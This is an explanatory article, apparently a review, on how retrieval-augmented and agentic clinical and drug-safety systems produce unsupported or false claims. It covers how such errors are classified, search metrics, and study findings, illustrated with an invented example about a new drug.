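# Hallucination and unsupported claims in clinical and drug-safety systems built on retrieval and language models

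## How these systems answer a question and what makes a claim unsupported

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems answer questions by searching a body of documents or records and then having a language model write a response from the results. Clinicians use these systems to look up treatments and to find information in a patient's record. Drug-safety staff use them in pharmacovigilance, the collection and assessment of reports of harm from medicines already on the market. The answers usually include citations, but they can still contain statements that none of the retrieved material supports, and such a statement may well have a citation beside it.

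### The main kinds of system

Literature assistants answer clinical questions from published research and guidelines. OpenEvidence, an American one, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early evaluations, describes it as RAG over curated sources. The user types a question in ordinary language, which can include details of a case, and gets a summary with a linked list of references. The system writes a new answer each time, even when the question is the same. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, asked its in-depth mode the same question about cervical screening twice, a month apart. The first answer had 13 references and the second had 23.

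Other systems search a single patient's record. At Duke University's hospitals, clinicians open a tool called Scout from the patient's chart and ask it, for example, to summarize an admission. Scout searches notes, laboratory results, medications, and pathology and imaging reports, and gives each claim a citation that links to the source note or data point. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months. It also cites an earlier trial in which reviewers checked 187 of Scout's claims by hand and found nothing fabricated. That is a good result, but the sample is small enough that the true rate of fabrication could still be as high as about 1.6%.

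Drug-safety systems work on product labels and on individual case safety reports, each of which describes a suspected adverse reaction in one patient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received more than two million such reports in 2025 through its Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), according to *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026). The paper presents MARCA, a system for judging whether a drug caused the event in a report. MARCA divides the job among several language-model agents, some of which can search expert-curated reference material.

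These kinds are already becoming harder to tell apart. *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, December 2026) reports that OpenEvidence now connects to any electronic health record system.

### One question, from index to answer

In an invented example, a hospital pharmacist asks a literature assistant whether drug X, approved four months ago, has been linked to liver failure. The assistant's index predates the approval, so it contains nothing about X. It does contain several papers on drug Y, an older drug in the same class, and one of them describes three patients who developed acute liver failure while taking Y.

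The operators built that index before the pharmacist typed anything. Their software split every document into passages, each perhaps a paragraph or a section long. Drug labels are easy to split because they have standard headings such as "Boxed Warning" and "Adverse Reactions". The collections can be very large. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) surveyed 35 published medical RAG studies and built a pipeline from the usual components. Their corpus held 23.9 million PubMed articles, 18 medical textbooks, a clinical reference work, 723,000 passages from clinical guidelines, and Wikipedia.

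A small neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. When the question comes in, an encoder does the same to the question. The system scores every passage *p* against the question *q*, typically by multiplying the two vectors together:

score(*q*, *p*) = *f*(*q*) · *g*(*p*)

Here *f* is the encoder for questions and *g* is the encoder for passages. The system sorts the passages by score and keeps the top *k*. Kim and colleagues set *k* at 16. Some designs add keyword matching. *heiDS at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025), an entry in a contest on answering questions from patient records, explores varying *k* with the question.

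Because *k* is fixed and the ranking is relative, the search returns the sixteen nearest passages however distant they are, unless someone has added a minimum score. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, Kim and colleagues' search returned passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and one of the two models used them in its answer. In the pharmacist's search, papers on drug Y score well because they share the question's drug class, organ and most of its vocabulary, and they fill the list because there are no passages about X to rank above them.

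Next, the software inserts the passages into the prompt, the text that the model receives, along with the question and some instructions. The heiDS prompt, a typical example, includes instructions to ground the answer "STRICTLY in the provided clinical note excerpts ONLY" and to end each statement with the number of the note sentence that supports it.

The model then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Unless the designers have added a separate step for citations, it writes them the same way, without looking anything up. In Kim and colleagues' tests, 11.1% of the references that GPT-4o gave matched no retrieved passage, as did 34.5% of those from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers searched by hand for a subset of these unmatched references and could not verify that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's existed. Both models are now old, so these figures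 are a poor guide to current rates, but invented references still get into answers the same way. A system can prevent this by accepting only the identifiers of passages it has supplied. Each citation then leads to a real passage, though that passage may not support the sentence.

### What changes with an agent

The pipeline above searches once and writes one answer. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, a review of 557 studies, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) distinguish the model, which supplies language and reasoning, from the agentic system around it. That system breaks a task into steps, calls databases and other software, tracks intermediate results and uses them to revise its approach.

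To answer the pharmacist's question, a drug-safety agent might request the label for X, query FAERS for reports that mention both X and liver failure, search the literature, and try again under the drug's chemical name before writing an answer. LabClaw's *Pharmacovigilance Safety Analyzer*, a set of reusable instructions for such an agent, has it draw on FAERS, FDA labels, clinical trials and a database on genes and drug response. It also has the agent create the report file before gathering any evidence and fill it in as it goes.

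Current models are fairly good at choosing and running tools. At Keio University Hospital in Tokyo, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *EHR-MCP*, connected GPT-4.1 to the hospital's record database and gave it six tasks taken from the infection control team's work. It consistently chose and ran the correct tools, though the test covered only eight patients. Some systems use many more sources, such as *DeepER-Med*, a research system for medical literature that calls 13 external services.

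The extra steps can prevent some errors and introduce others. An agent that finds nothing about X in one database can try another, which a single-pass system cannot do. But the next step uses whatever a tool returns, including an empty result, and a misspelled drug name can produce the same empty result as a drug with no reports. An agent's settings can also keep it from finding evidence. Yeh and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, Scout's operators replaced the option of searching a patient's whole history with a two-year window. An allergic reaction recorded only in a 2019 note would fall outside that window, however well the model read what it was given.

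### Claims, and two ways they can go wrong

A claim is a single statement that someone can check by itself. Kim and colleagues define an "atomic statement" in nearly the same way. One sentence often contains several claims. For example, "Drug Y belongs to the same class as drug X and has caused liver failure" makes one claim about classification and another about harm, and the evidence might support only one of them.

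A claim is *faithful* if it follows from the evidence supplied to the model, and *unsupported* if that evidence does not back it. A claim is *factual* if it is true, whether or not the evidence supports it. The common term "hallucination" covers both unsupported and false output, and people who use it often don't specify which they mean.

With a few more invented facts, the drug X example can show all four combinations. Suppose that X raises liver enzymes in some patients, as its trials found, but the index lacks those trials. Suppose also that nobody taking X has had liver failure, and that one of the papers on Y misprints the trial's rate of 1.2% as 12%.

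| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "Three patients developed acute liver failure while taking drug Y." A retrieved paper describes the cases. | "Drug Y raised liver enzymes in 12% of trial patients." The retrieved passage does give 12%, but it is a misprint. |
| **Unsupported** | "Drug X can raise liver enzymes." This is correct, but no retrieved passage mentions X. | "Three patients developed acute liver failure while taking drug X." The patients were taking Y. |

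The true but unsupported claim is still a problem because the pharmacist can't tell it from the false one beside it. Both concern X and sound reasonable, and the retrieved papers confirm neither. The misprint is a different problem, because a reader who checks the citation will find the misprinted 12% there and be reassured.

Real cases can be hard to place in the table. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) gives an example from a model's summary of a doctor-patient conversation. The patient reports weight gain and confirms infertility, and the doctor diagnoses acanthosis nigricans, a darkening of the skin. The summary adds polycystic ovary syndrome as an explanation, although nobody in the conversation mentions it. This explanation is medically plausible and might be true of this patient, but it is still unsupported, and the paper points out that a clinician could order hormone tests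 because of it.

Support can also be partial. Kim and colleagues had their annotators mark a passage as partial support when it was relevant but a reader would need further assumptions or outside knowledge to reach the statement. The statement "Drug X may carry a risk of liver failure, since drug Y does" would roughly fit this category if the passage came from a paper on Y. A pharmacist might accept the assumption that the two drugs behave alike, but the papers on Y cannot establish it.

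Checking whether a claim is faithful requires only the claim and the retrieved passages, but checking whether it is factual requires medical knowledge, and experts disagree more about factuality. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Kim and colleagues' annotators reached 0.76 on whether a passage supported a statement and 0.51 on whether a model's statement was factual. A good score on one check is weak evidence of a good score on the other, and most researchers have run only one of them. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 157 health care studies, found that only 41 had checked answers against the retrieved evidence, not counting comparisons with an external answer key.

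### Why retrieval was expected to help, and what it leaves open

A language model without a search engine answers from parametric knowledge, the information stored in its weights during training. *DoAtlas-1* (2026) traces retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues, who connected such a model to a document search so that its answers could draw on text outside the weights. This is useful in medicine because new guidelines and drug approvals appear after a model's training ends, and because models answering from memory also produce references that nobody can find. If the right passage is in the prompt, the model has less need to recall information, and the reader has a source to check.

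In *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) note that developers widely promoted retrieval and citations as a cure for hallucination, and argue that even literally accurate extracts can mislead patients. EMARKETER reported OpenEvidence's position that its product does not hallucinate, because it won't answer without concrete evidence.

In Kim and colleagues' expert evaluation, adding retrieval lowered the share of GPT-4o's responses with no factual error from 68% to 62%. The newer GPT-5.4 lost 2.6 percentage points of accuracy on five sets of medical questions when the researchers added conventional retrieval. Poor search was part of the reason. The researchers also suggest that strong models have already learned most of what such questions test, so the retrieved passages add little and sometimes distract. They say retrieval still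 has a purpose. It should matter most for recent guidelines and a patient's own records, which the usual benchmarks rarely include. The same is true of a drug approved four months ago.

Better search would not settle the matter either. *CARE-RAG* tested models on questions about guidelines for a trauma therapy and found that errors persisted even with authoritative passages in the prompt. The reason lies in how the model produces text. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

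P(answer | question, passages) = ∏ₜ P(tokenₜ | question, passages, earlier tokens; θ)

Every term in the formula depends on both the retrieved passages and θ, the model's trained weights. Retrieval changes the probability of each word, which is often very useful. But no term becomes zero just because a claim lacks a source, so the model can produce a plausible statement about liver enzymes from θ alone.

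The model's training and the instruction in the prompt keep it to the passages, but it may follow that instruction imperfectly. The instruction can also be counterproductive. For example, the heiDS prompt requires at least one sentence in every answer to carry a citation, which, taken literally, forbids simply replying that none of the excerpts bears on the question.

The pharmacist needs the system to report that it found nothing about drug X and to label clearly that its findings are about drug Y. The system could instead write that three patients on X had liver failure and cite the paper on Y, or rely on parametric knowledge to reassure the pharmacist that the trials of X raised no concern. The first mistake is common, and *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) found it in a deployed clinical system, more often for recently approved drugs.

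## How the failures are classified

Researchers classify these failures by type, by possible harm, or by how the system used its evidence. They also define errors differently, so a mistake that counts as serious under one scheme may not count at all under another.

### Three meanings of "hallucination"

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Yubin Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines a medical hallucination as any misleading medical content that a model generates. This definition depends on the content's effect on the reader, not on whether evidence supports it. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) studies notes that a model wrote from consultation transcripts, and defines a hallucination as a sentence that the transcript does not support. *Hallucinations in medical devices*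 (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues at the FDA, 2025) reserves the word for errors that look plausible to the person using the device.

Many people object to the term "hallucination". In medicine, it means perceiving something that isn't there, and a language model perceives nothing when it writes a false sentence. The word also suggests an occasional malfunction, although the model produces false statements by the same process as true ones. Some writers prefer "confabulation", but that is also a psychiatric term, used for patients who fill gaps in their memory with invented events.

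Researchers have not settled on one definition of "hallucination", so two papers can each report a "hallucination rate" and be measuring different things. This weakens the usual argument for keeping the term, which is that it is too well established to replace and that a clear definition matters more than the name. Granstedt and colleagues take roughly this position, keeping the word but narrowing it because plausible errors get past the checks that catch ordinary faults.

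### Sorting by type

Yubin Kim and colleagues sort errors into five groups: factual errors, outdated references, spurious correlations, fabricated sources or guidelines, and incomplete chains of reasoning. Some of these groups describe what is wrong with a statement and others describe how the model came to make it, so one error can belong to two groups. A finer list has twelve types, including "input-conflicting", such as recommending amoxicillin to a patient whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy, and "non-factual", such as recommending a drug that doesn't exist.

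The researchers also tested 11 models on Med-HALT, a set of questions designed to provoke hallucinations. Some are multiple-choice questions with no correct option, some are nonsense, and some ask for the title of an article from its PubMed number. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses a quarter of a point, so with *C* correct and *W* wrong answers out of *N*,

score = (*C* − 0.25*W*) / *N*

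A model that gets 80% right scores 0.75. General-purpose models did better than models with special medical training, some of which hallucinated on around 60% of the questions. Telling a model to reason step by step helped fairly consistently. Internet search helped one of the strongest models noticeably and others only a little. All these models are now out of date, but the comparison is still a warning against assuming that medical training makes a model more reliable.

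Physicians who audited the remaining errors traced 64 to 72% of them to faulty reasoning. If that holds more widely, better search would not fix most errors.

However, such a figure depends on reviewers agreeing on the type of each error. In the first version of the paper, seven reviewers with medical training independently labeled errors in models' answers about 20 published hospital cases. On a scale from 0 (no overlap between their labels) to 1 (complete overlap), their agreement was 0.27 for the type of error and 0.35 for the level of risk. The paper describes this agreement as moderate, which seems to overstate it.

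Three reviewers gave one of GPT-4o's answers three different labels because each objected to a different problem. The model had to put a patient's history in order. One reviewer noticed that it had left out a gastric bypass operation from six years earlier that was important to the diagnosis, and chose the label "other unsupported", which doesn't fit an omission well. A second objected to the handling of two earlier visits to the doctor, and a third to findings placed at the wrong times.

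Asgari and colleagues sort hallucinations into only four types. A *fabrication* is something absent from the transcript, and a *negation* contradicts a clinically relevant fact. A *causality* error is a guess at the cause of a condition, and a *contextual* error mixes unrelated topics. Of the 191 hallucinations they found, 82 were fabrications and 56 were negations. The negations, which worried them most, tended to appear in the plan for the patient's care, where a reader who had not heard the consultation could not tell which version was right.

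### Sorting by possible harm

The same study graded every error by its possible consequences. Asgari and colleagues produced 450 notes from 18 experiments, each with 25 mock primary care consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They marked an error as *major* if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and as *minor* if not. For major errors, they then combined the likelihood of the error with the harm it might do, on a scale running up to multiple deaths, as manufacturers do for medical devices.

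They also counted *omissions*, clinically relevant statements in the transcript that the note left out. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained hallucinations, 84 of them major. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes wrongly left out 1,712 (3.45%), and 286 of those omissions were major. The paper emphasizes that hallucinations were more likely to be major than omissions were (44% against 17%). But omissions were so much more frequent that they made up about three-quarters of all major errors, which a check of only what the notes contained would have missed.

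The rates come from one model, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and all the authors worked for Tortus AI, a company that was developing a product of this kind. The rates also average over good and bad designs. Rewriting the prompt reduced major omissions from 24 to 10 across 25 notes, and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. Having the model extract a list of facts before writing the note raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25. Notes that doctors wrote themselves had slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes and fewer omissions.

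Other studies report much higher rates. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, gives hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, which concerns stroke, a single model had a hallucination rate of 33.6% and an omission rate of 38.5%. A team of agents reduced these to 20.6% and 24.5%. The tasks and models differ, and the unit of counting can differ too. The GPT-4 notes had 191 hallucinations, a rate of 1.47% per sentence. If each had been in a different note, 42% of the notes would have contained one.

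Granstedt and colleagues also separate errors that can affect a decision, which they call *impactful*, from *benign* ones. Their second scale is plausibility. They call an error a hallucination once its plausibility passes a threshold that depends on the task and the user. For instance, a diagnosis wrongly inserted into a summary of a patient's record would look plausible to almost any doctor except one who knew the patient well. Users tend to catch obvious errors, so a device that makes fewer impactful errors than its predecessor could still do more harm if its errors are harder to spot.

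An error that is harmless in one use of an answer may cause harm in a later one. Suppose the literature assistant gives the wrong month for drug X's approval. The error does not affect the pharmacist's question about liver failure, but if somebody later copies the date into a safety review and uses it to work out how long patients have been taking the drug, it could distort the estimate of risk. A grade of harm therefore applies to one use of an answer, and whoever assigns it has to guess at the later uses.

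Plausibility is also hard to measure because people can't report errors they don't notice. Yubin Kim and colleagues surveyed 70 clinicians about hallucinations. (The project's web page gives 75 respondents, including researchers.) Many had encountered hallucinations in literature reviews and clinical decisions, and they said they checked other sources or asked colleagues. The survey is good evidence that hallucinations occur in real work, but it can't show how often, since it covers only the errors that respondents recognized.

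### Sorting by use of the evidence

A model can answer correctly even when the search fails, if it learned the answer in training or guessed it. A test that scores only correctness would count this as a success for the whole system. *RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) tries to separate these "lucky guesses" from answers that came from the evidence.

They asked 59 questions about US guidelines on preventive care. For each question, their software checked whether any of the three retrieved passages contained the reference answer, by looking for matching words or a similar meaning. A second language model then scored how closely the system's response followed the passages, and a score of 0.7 or more counted as following them. The two checks give four categories, shown here with the number of questions that their published percentages imply for the best-performing system:

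| | Response follows the passages | Response does not follow them |
|---|---|---|
| **Search found the answer** | Effective use: 29 | Information blindness: 5 |
| **Search did not find it** | Lucky guess: 20 | Correct rejection: 5 |

The system's overall accuracy was 71%, but only 49% of its responses counted as effective use. The paper's main warning is the 34% in the "lucky guess" category.

That category's name is misleading because neither check tests whether the response was correct. Effective use and lucky guesses together account for 49 responses, but 71% accuracy means that only about 42 responses were correct, so at least seven of the 49 must have been wrong. A safer estimate compares accuracy with the search results. The search found the answer to 34 questions, so at least eight correct responses had no answer in the retrieved passages. This assumes that the software detected the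 answer whenever it was there, but it could have missed a paraphrase.

Eight out of 59 is still a substantial share, and the problem would probably be worse for drug X. A model can often reproduce the recommendations of a well-known guideline because the guideline was in its training data. That data would contain much less about a drug approved four months ago, so high accuracy on familiar questions may not carry over to new ones.

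### The schemes applied to drug X

The pharmacist's question shows how much the schemes differ. Suppose also that all three patients who had liver failure on drug Y had taken an overdose of acetaminophen, which can itself destroy the liver, and that the retrieved passage mentions the overdoses. The table gives a plausible reading of how each scheme would treat five possible answers, with columns for the schemes from Yubin Kim's, Asgari's and Granstedt's teams.

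| Answer | By type | By support and severity | By plausibility and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three patients had liver failure on drug X. (They were taking Y.) | Error, but several types fit | Major hallucination | Impactful hallucination |
| Drug X can raise liver enzymes. (True, but in no passage.) | Probably no error | Hallucination | No error |
| Drug Y raised liver enzymes in 12% of patients. (The passage has a misprint for 1.2%.) | Factual error | No error | Hallucination |
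| Three patients had liver failure on drug Y. (The overdoses are left out.) | Misleading, but no type fits well | Major omission | Unclear |
| An accurate summary of the papers on Y, which never mentions that the search found nothing on X. | Misleading, but no type fits well | No error | Unclear |

All three schemes count the false claim about patients on drug X, an example of misattributed evidence, as a failure. This is their only point of agreement, largely because Asgari and colleagues' scheme is based on whether an answer is faithful, while the other two are based on whether its content is false or misleading.

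The answer that omits the overdoses is an example of misleading selection. Every statement in it is faithful and factual, but a pharmacist who read it would overestimate the danger. Asgari and colleagues' method detects this kind of failure because their reviewers read the source as well as the note. It doesn't detect the failure in the last answer in the table, because their reviewers looked for source sentences missing from the note, and the retrieved passages contain no sentence about drug X.

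RAG-X grades the whole response, and here its labels can be badly wrong. If the system assured the pharmacist from memory that the trials of X had raised no concern, RAG-X would record a "correct rejection" because the search had failed and the response did not follow the passages, even though the system had rejected nothing and given a false reassurance.

### Sorting by stage

A developer or investigator mainly needs to know where the process failed. RAG-X comes closest to showing this because it checks the search separately from the writing. A fuller classification by stage has three classes.

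*Evidence missed* means that relevant evidence existed but never reached the model. For example, the trials of drug X had found raised liver enzymes, but the assistant's index did not include those trials. Another example is an old allergy note that falls outside a two-year search window.

*Evidence misused* means that the model received relevant passages but its answer misrepresents them, for example by attaching a finding to the wrong drug, overstating it or contradicting it. This class also includes misleading selection, such as leaving out the overdoses.

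An omission can therefore belong to either class. The system missed the evidence if the search never returned the passage about the overdoses, and misused it if the model had the passage but left the overdoses out. The answer could be word for word the same in both cases, so to tell which occurred, an investigator needs the trace, the stored record of the query, searches, returned passages and output.

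*Absence not reported* means that the search returned nothing relevant and the answer omits this. Examples include the accurate summary of papers on drug Y, the false reassurance from memory, and an answer written after a database query failed without an error message. Researchers have developed more detailed labels for the last case.

One answer can involve several of these failures. The claim that three patients on drug X had liver failure involves all three failures, because the index lacked the trials of X, the model attributed cases from drug Y to X, and the answer omitted that the search had found nothing about X. Adding the trials to the index might have prevented this claim, but the system would probably still make the same mistake with the next new drug.

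Sorting errors by stage doesn't show how serious they are, so each error also needs a grade such as major or minor. The misprinted 12% doesn't fit any class in this scheme, because no stage of the system went wrong.

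## When the search misses the evidence

A similarity search with no minimum score almost always returns results, while a search for an exact name can return none. Elastic, a company that makes search software, warns in its documentation that such a similarity search "always tries to return k nearest neighbors". Elastic also warns about filters. If a filter, such as a two-year limit on a patient's notes, removes every relevant document, the search still returns up to k results from the documents that remain.

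The model usually receives the passages as plain text, without their scores. A prompt built from sixteen useless passages therefore looks much like one built from sixteen good ones, with the same length, format and instruction to answer from the excerpts. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that when the passages were not enough to answer a question, every model tested often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

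A minimum similarity score would probably have removed the passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy. It would be less useful to the pharmacist asking about drug X, because the papers on drug Y are similar to the question even though they don't help answer it.

### Three measures of a search

To measure this problem, Kim and colleagues began with *must-have statements*, the individual facts that an adequate answer has to contain. They counted a passage as relevant if it fully or partly supported at least one of them. For a single question, let *r* be the number of relevant passages among the top *k*, *m* the number of must-have statements, and *s* the number of those statements that at least one of the *k* passages supports. Then:

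- Precision@*k* = *r* / *k*, averaged over all questions
- Coverage@*k* = *s* / *m*, averaged over all questions
- Miss@*k* = the share of questions for which *r* = 0

Suppose that the pharmacist's assistant retrieves four passages for each of three questions.

| Question | Relevant passages | Must-have statements supported | Precision@4 | Coverage@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has drug X been linked to liver failure? | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0% |
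| How should doctors monitor the liver in patients on drug Y? | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 50% | 75% |
| Can patients on drug Y take acetaminophen? | 1 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 25% | 50% |
| Average | | | 25% | 42% |

One of the three questions has no relevant passage among its four results, so Miss@4 is 33%. Retrieving more passages can raise coverage and never lowers it, but it tends to reduce precision. If the search added a fifth passage to each list and all three new passages were irrelevant, precision would fall to 20%.

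Miss@*k* does not show why a search failed. It counts a question the same way whether the answer is missing from the index or ranked just below the cutoff. Operators would need to add documents in the first case and improve the ranking in the second.

### An expert audit of 200 questions

Kim and colleagues released their study in November 2025 and revised it in December 2026. They used 100 real patient questions from an online consultation service and 100 practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, answered each question with and without retrieval, producing 800 answers. Nine medical students compared the passages and citations with 1,924 must-have statements. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged the answers without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval. The two groups made 80,482 judgments in total.

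On average, only about 3.5 of the top 16 passages for each question (21.8%) were relevant. For 31% of questions, none were. Together, the passages supported 40.7% of the must-have statements.

Coverage was lower on the exam questions (27.8%) than on the patient questions (53.6%). An exam question typically describes a patient without naming the diagnosis, so the passage needed to answer it may share few words with the question. The exam figures are a little less certain because GPT-4o chose the must-have statements for those questions. A medical student who checked a sample agreed with 81% of its choices.

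The remaining results depend on the age of the two models, but these search results don't, because the pipeline searched with the original question before either model wrote anything.

Even when the search found relevant passages, GPT-4o cited about half of them and Llama about a quarter. Most of the retrieved passages that the models cited were irrelevant. In one answer, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that used that dose but did not examine its safety.

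Retrieval made the answers slightly worse overall. The share of answers with no factual error fell by 6 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 1 point for Llama, from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share that covered every must-have statement fell by 2.5 and 2 points, respectively. The share of individual must-have statements covered fell by 0.3 points for GPT-4o and 5.3 for Llama. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. The largest, GPT-4o's 6-point fall, amounts to 12 of 200 answers, and the experts agreed only moderately about what was factual.

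Tracing each must-have statement back to the search gives a more informative result. The table shows how completely the answers covered these statements without retrieval and with it.

| Supporting passage | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Found and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Found but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not found | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

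The models more often omitted a fact when the search missed the evidence for it, even though they had been able to supply that fact from parametric knowledge. A failed search can therefore remove correct information from an answer as well as add wrong information. The difference between the cited and uncited rows is harder to interpret, because a model that states a fact is also more likely to cite something for it.

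### Repairing the pipeline

Kim and colleagues then made two changes. First, they had the model answer the question from memory and used that draft, including its reasoning, as the search query. The draft for an exam question would usually name a diagnosis, which gives the search better words to match. Second, they trained a small model on the experts' judgments to discard irrelevant passages. This filter examined the top 256 passages and kept up to 32. If it kept none, the model answered without retrieved passages.

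They tested nine models on 2,374 questions from five medical benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy, from the weakest model to the strongest.

| Model | No retrieval | Conventional retrieval | Repaired retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
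| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

The repaired pipeline beat the conventional one for every model, but the two strongest models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4, still did best with no retrieval. On 1,278 published clinical cases, GPT-5.4 scored 5 points lower with conventional retrieval than with none, and 1 point lower with the repaired version. The 1-point loss is within the range of chance, so GPT-5.4 appears to have gained nothing from retrieval. On the same cases, Llama-3.1-8B gained 5 points from the repairs. On 2,019 real dermatology consultations, Llama's first-choice diagnosis matched a recorded one 10.5 points more often with the repaired pipeline than without retrieval, but conventional retrieval had already provided 8.2 of those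 points.

The repairs seem to have improved searches that were already partly working, but not those that failed. Experts checked 27 of the clinical cases and found that the share of relevant passages in the top eight rose from 41.7% to 53.7%. But the repaired search found nothing relevant in six cases, compared with five for the conventional search. One reason is that a search based on a draft answer inherits the draft's mistakes. For a child with ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne infection, the model's draft diagnosis was parvovirus, and the search returned nothing on the correct diagnosis. A draft about drug X would probably have the same problem, since a model with little information about X would have to base its draft on similar drugs, and the search would then return passages about drug Y.

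### Agents that search for themselves

Agents can search again after a poor result. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tests how well they find and report the evidence on 65 questions about treatments, drawn from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Cochrane reviews combine the available trials on a question and rate how certain the conclusion is. Four open-weight agents searched PubMed and Europe PMC, and a language model graded their answers against the review's conclusion, certainty rating and findings on harm. Answers scoring below 0.6 out of 1 failed.

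The agents found the relevant review in 83 to 87% of runs, and failed far less often when they did. Of the 639 answers from agents that read the review, 2.3% failed, all because of citation penalties. Of the 114 answers from agents that never retrieved it, 29.8% failed. Harder questions could explain part of this gap, since Gumus did not assign which agents read the review. But the gap was also large on the 42 questions where some runs read the review and others didn't.

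One agent found a 2020 Cochrane review whose record was marked as replaced by newer reviews, but the agent didn't look for them. It reported low certainty, although the current review found high-certainty evidence that the treatment makes no difference. This failure is harder to notice than a search that returns irrelevant results, because the older review was a good source on the right question.

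Gumus also ran 40 of the questions with the reviews hidden and the search limited to earlier publications. Average scores fell from 0.82–0.88 to 0.32–0.57, partly because 43 of the 160 runs reached their message limit without answering. Of the 17 failed answers that an AI assistant examined, 10 understated the certainty of the evidence and 2 overstated it. The agents that understated it had accurately reported what they could find, which is much safer than inventing a result.

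The answers were not always this cautious. In the same sample, 7 of 11 passing answers overstated the certainty of the evidence. Even when the agents had the review, 18% of answers described its findings too strongly, for example by stating without qualification that a treatment "makes little or no difference" when the evidence was weak. The agents were not the strongest available, and physicians have not yet checked the grading.

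### When retrieved evidence distracts

A search can also look in the wrong kind of source. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, tested systems on 1,752 health claims, each of which the evidence supports, contradicts or does not address. Some claims came from research abstracts and others from news and public-health fact-checks, but the systems searched only PubMed. For claims known to come from a particular PubMed article, the top ten results included that article 22% of the time.

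Language models asked only for a verdict had a macro-F1 of 0.33 when given the claim alone, 0.34 with retrieved abstracts and 0.65 with the reference evidence. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives the three possible verdicts equal weight. The models could use good evidence, but the search rarely found it.

Deka and Singh also measured how much of the benefit of the reference evidence the search recovered. For each claim, they took the probability that a classifier gave to the correct verdict from the claim alone (*p*_C), with retrieved abstracts (*p*_R) and with reference evidence (*p*_G). The share recovered is

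(*p*_R − *p*_C) / (*p*_G − *p*_C)

If the classifier's probability for the correct verdict rises from 40% to 80% with the reference evidence and to 60% with the retrieved abstracts, the search has recovered half the benefit, giving a value of 0.5. A negative value means the abstracts lowered that probability. The researchers limited each value to between −1 and 1 and averaged over claims where the reference evidence helped. The average was 0.68 for claims from PubMedQA, a set of questions based on PubMed abstracts, and −0.38 for PUBHEALTH, a large set of public-health claims.

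Results on HealthFC, a smaller set of health claims, did not fit the pattern neatly, because retrieval hurt the classifiers but helped the language models. The pattern still suggests searching only where the source fits the question. In a simulation, doing so raised the language models' score to 0.38. That score is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose where to search using the same claims they used to measure the result.

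Retrieving relevant passages may not be enough if irrelevant ones are mixed in. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, selected 100 research questions for which every search method had returned enough information to answer. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy was 41% with no documents and 66% with keyword search, but it fell to 26% when the researchers added 20 unrelated documents. Qwen2.5-72B did not benefit from the retrieved passages even without the unrelated documents. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at ignoring irrelevant text, but GPT-5.4's losses suggest that the problem persists.

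### Whether retrieval reduces hallucination

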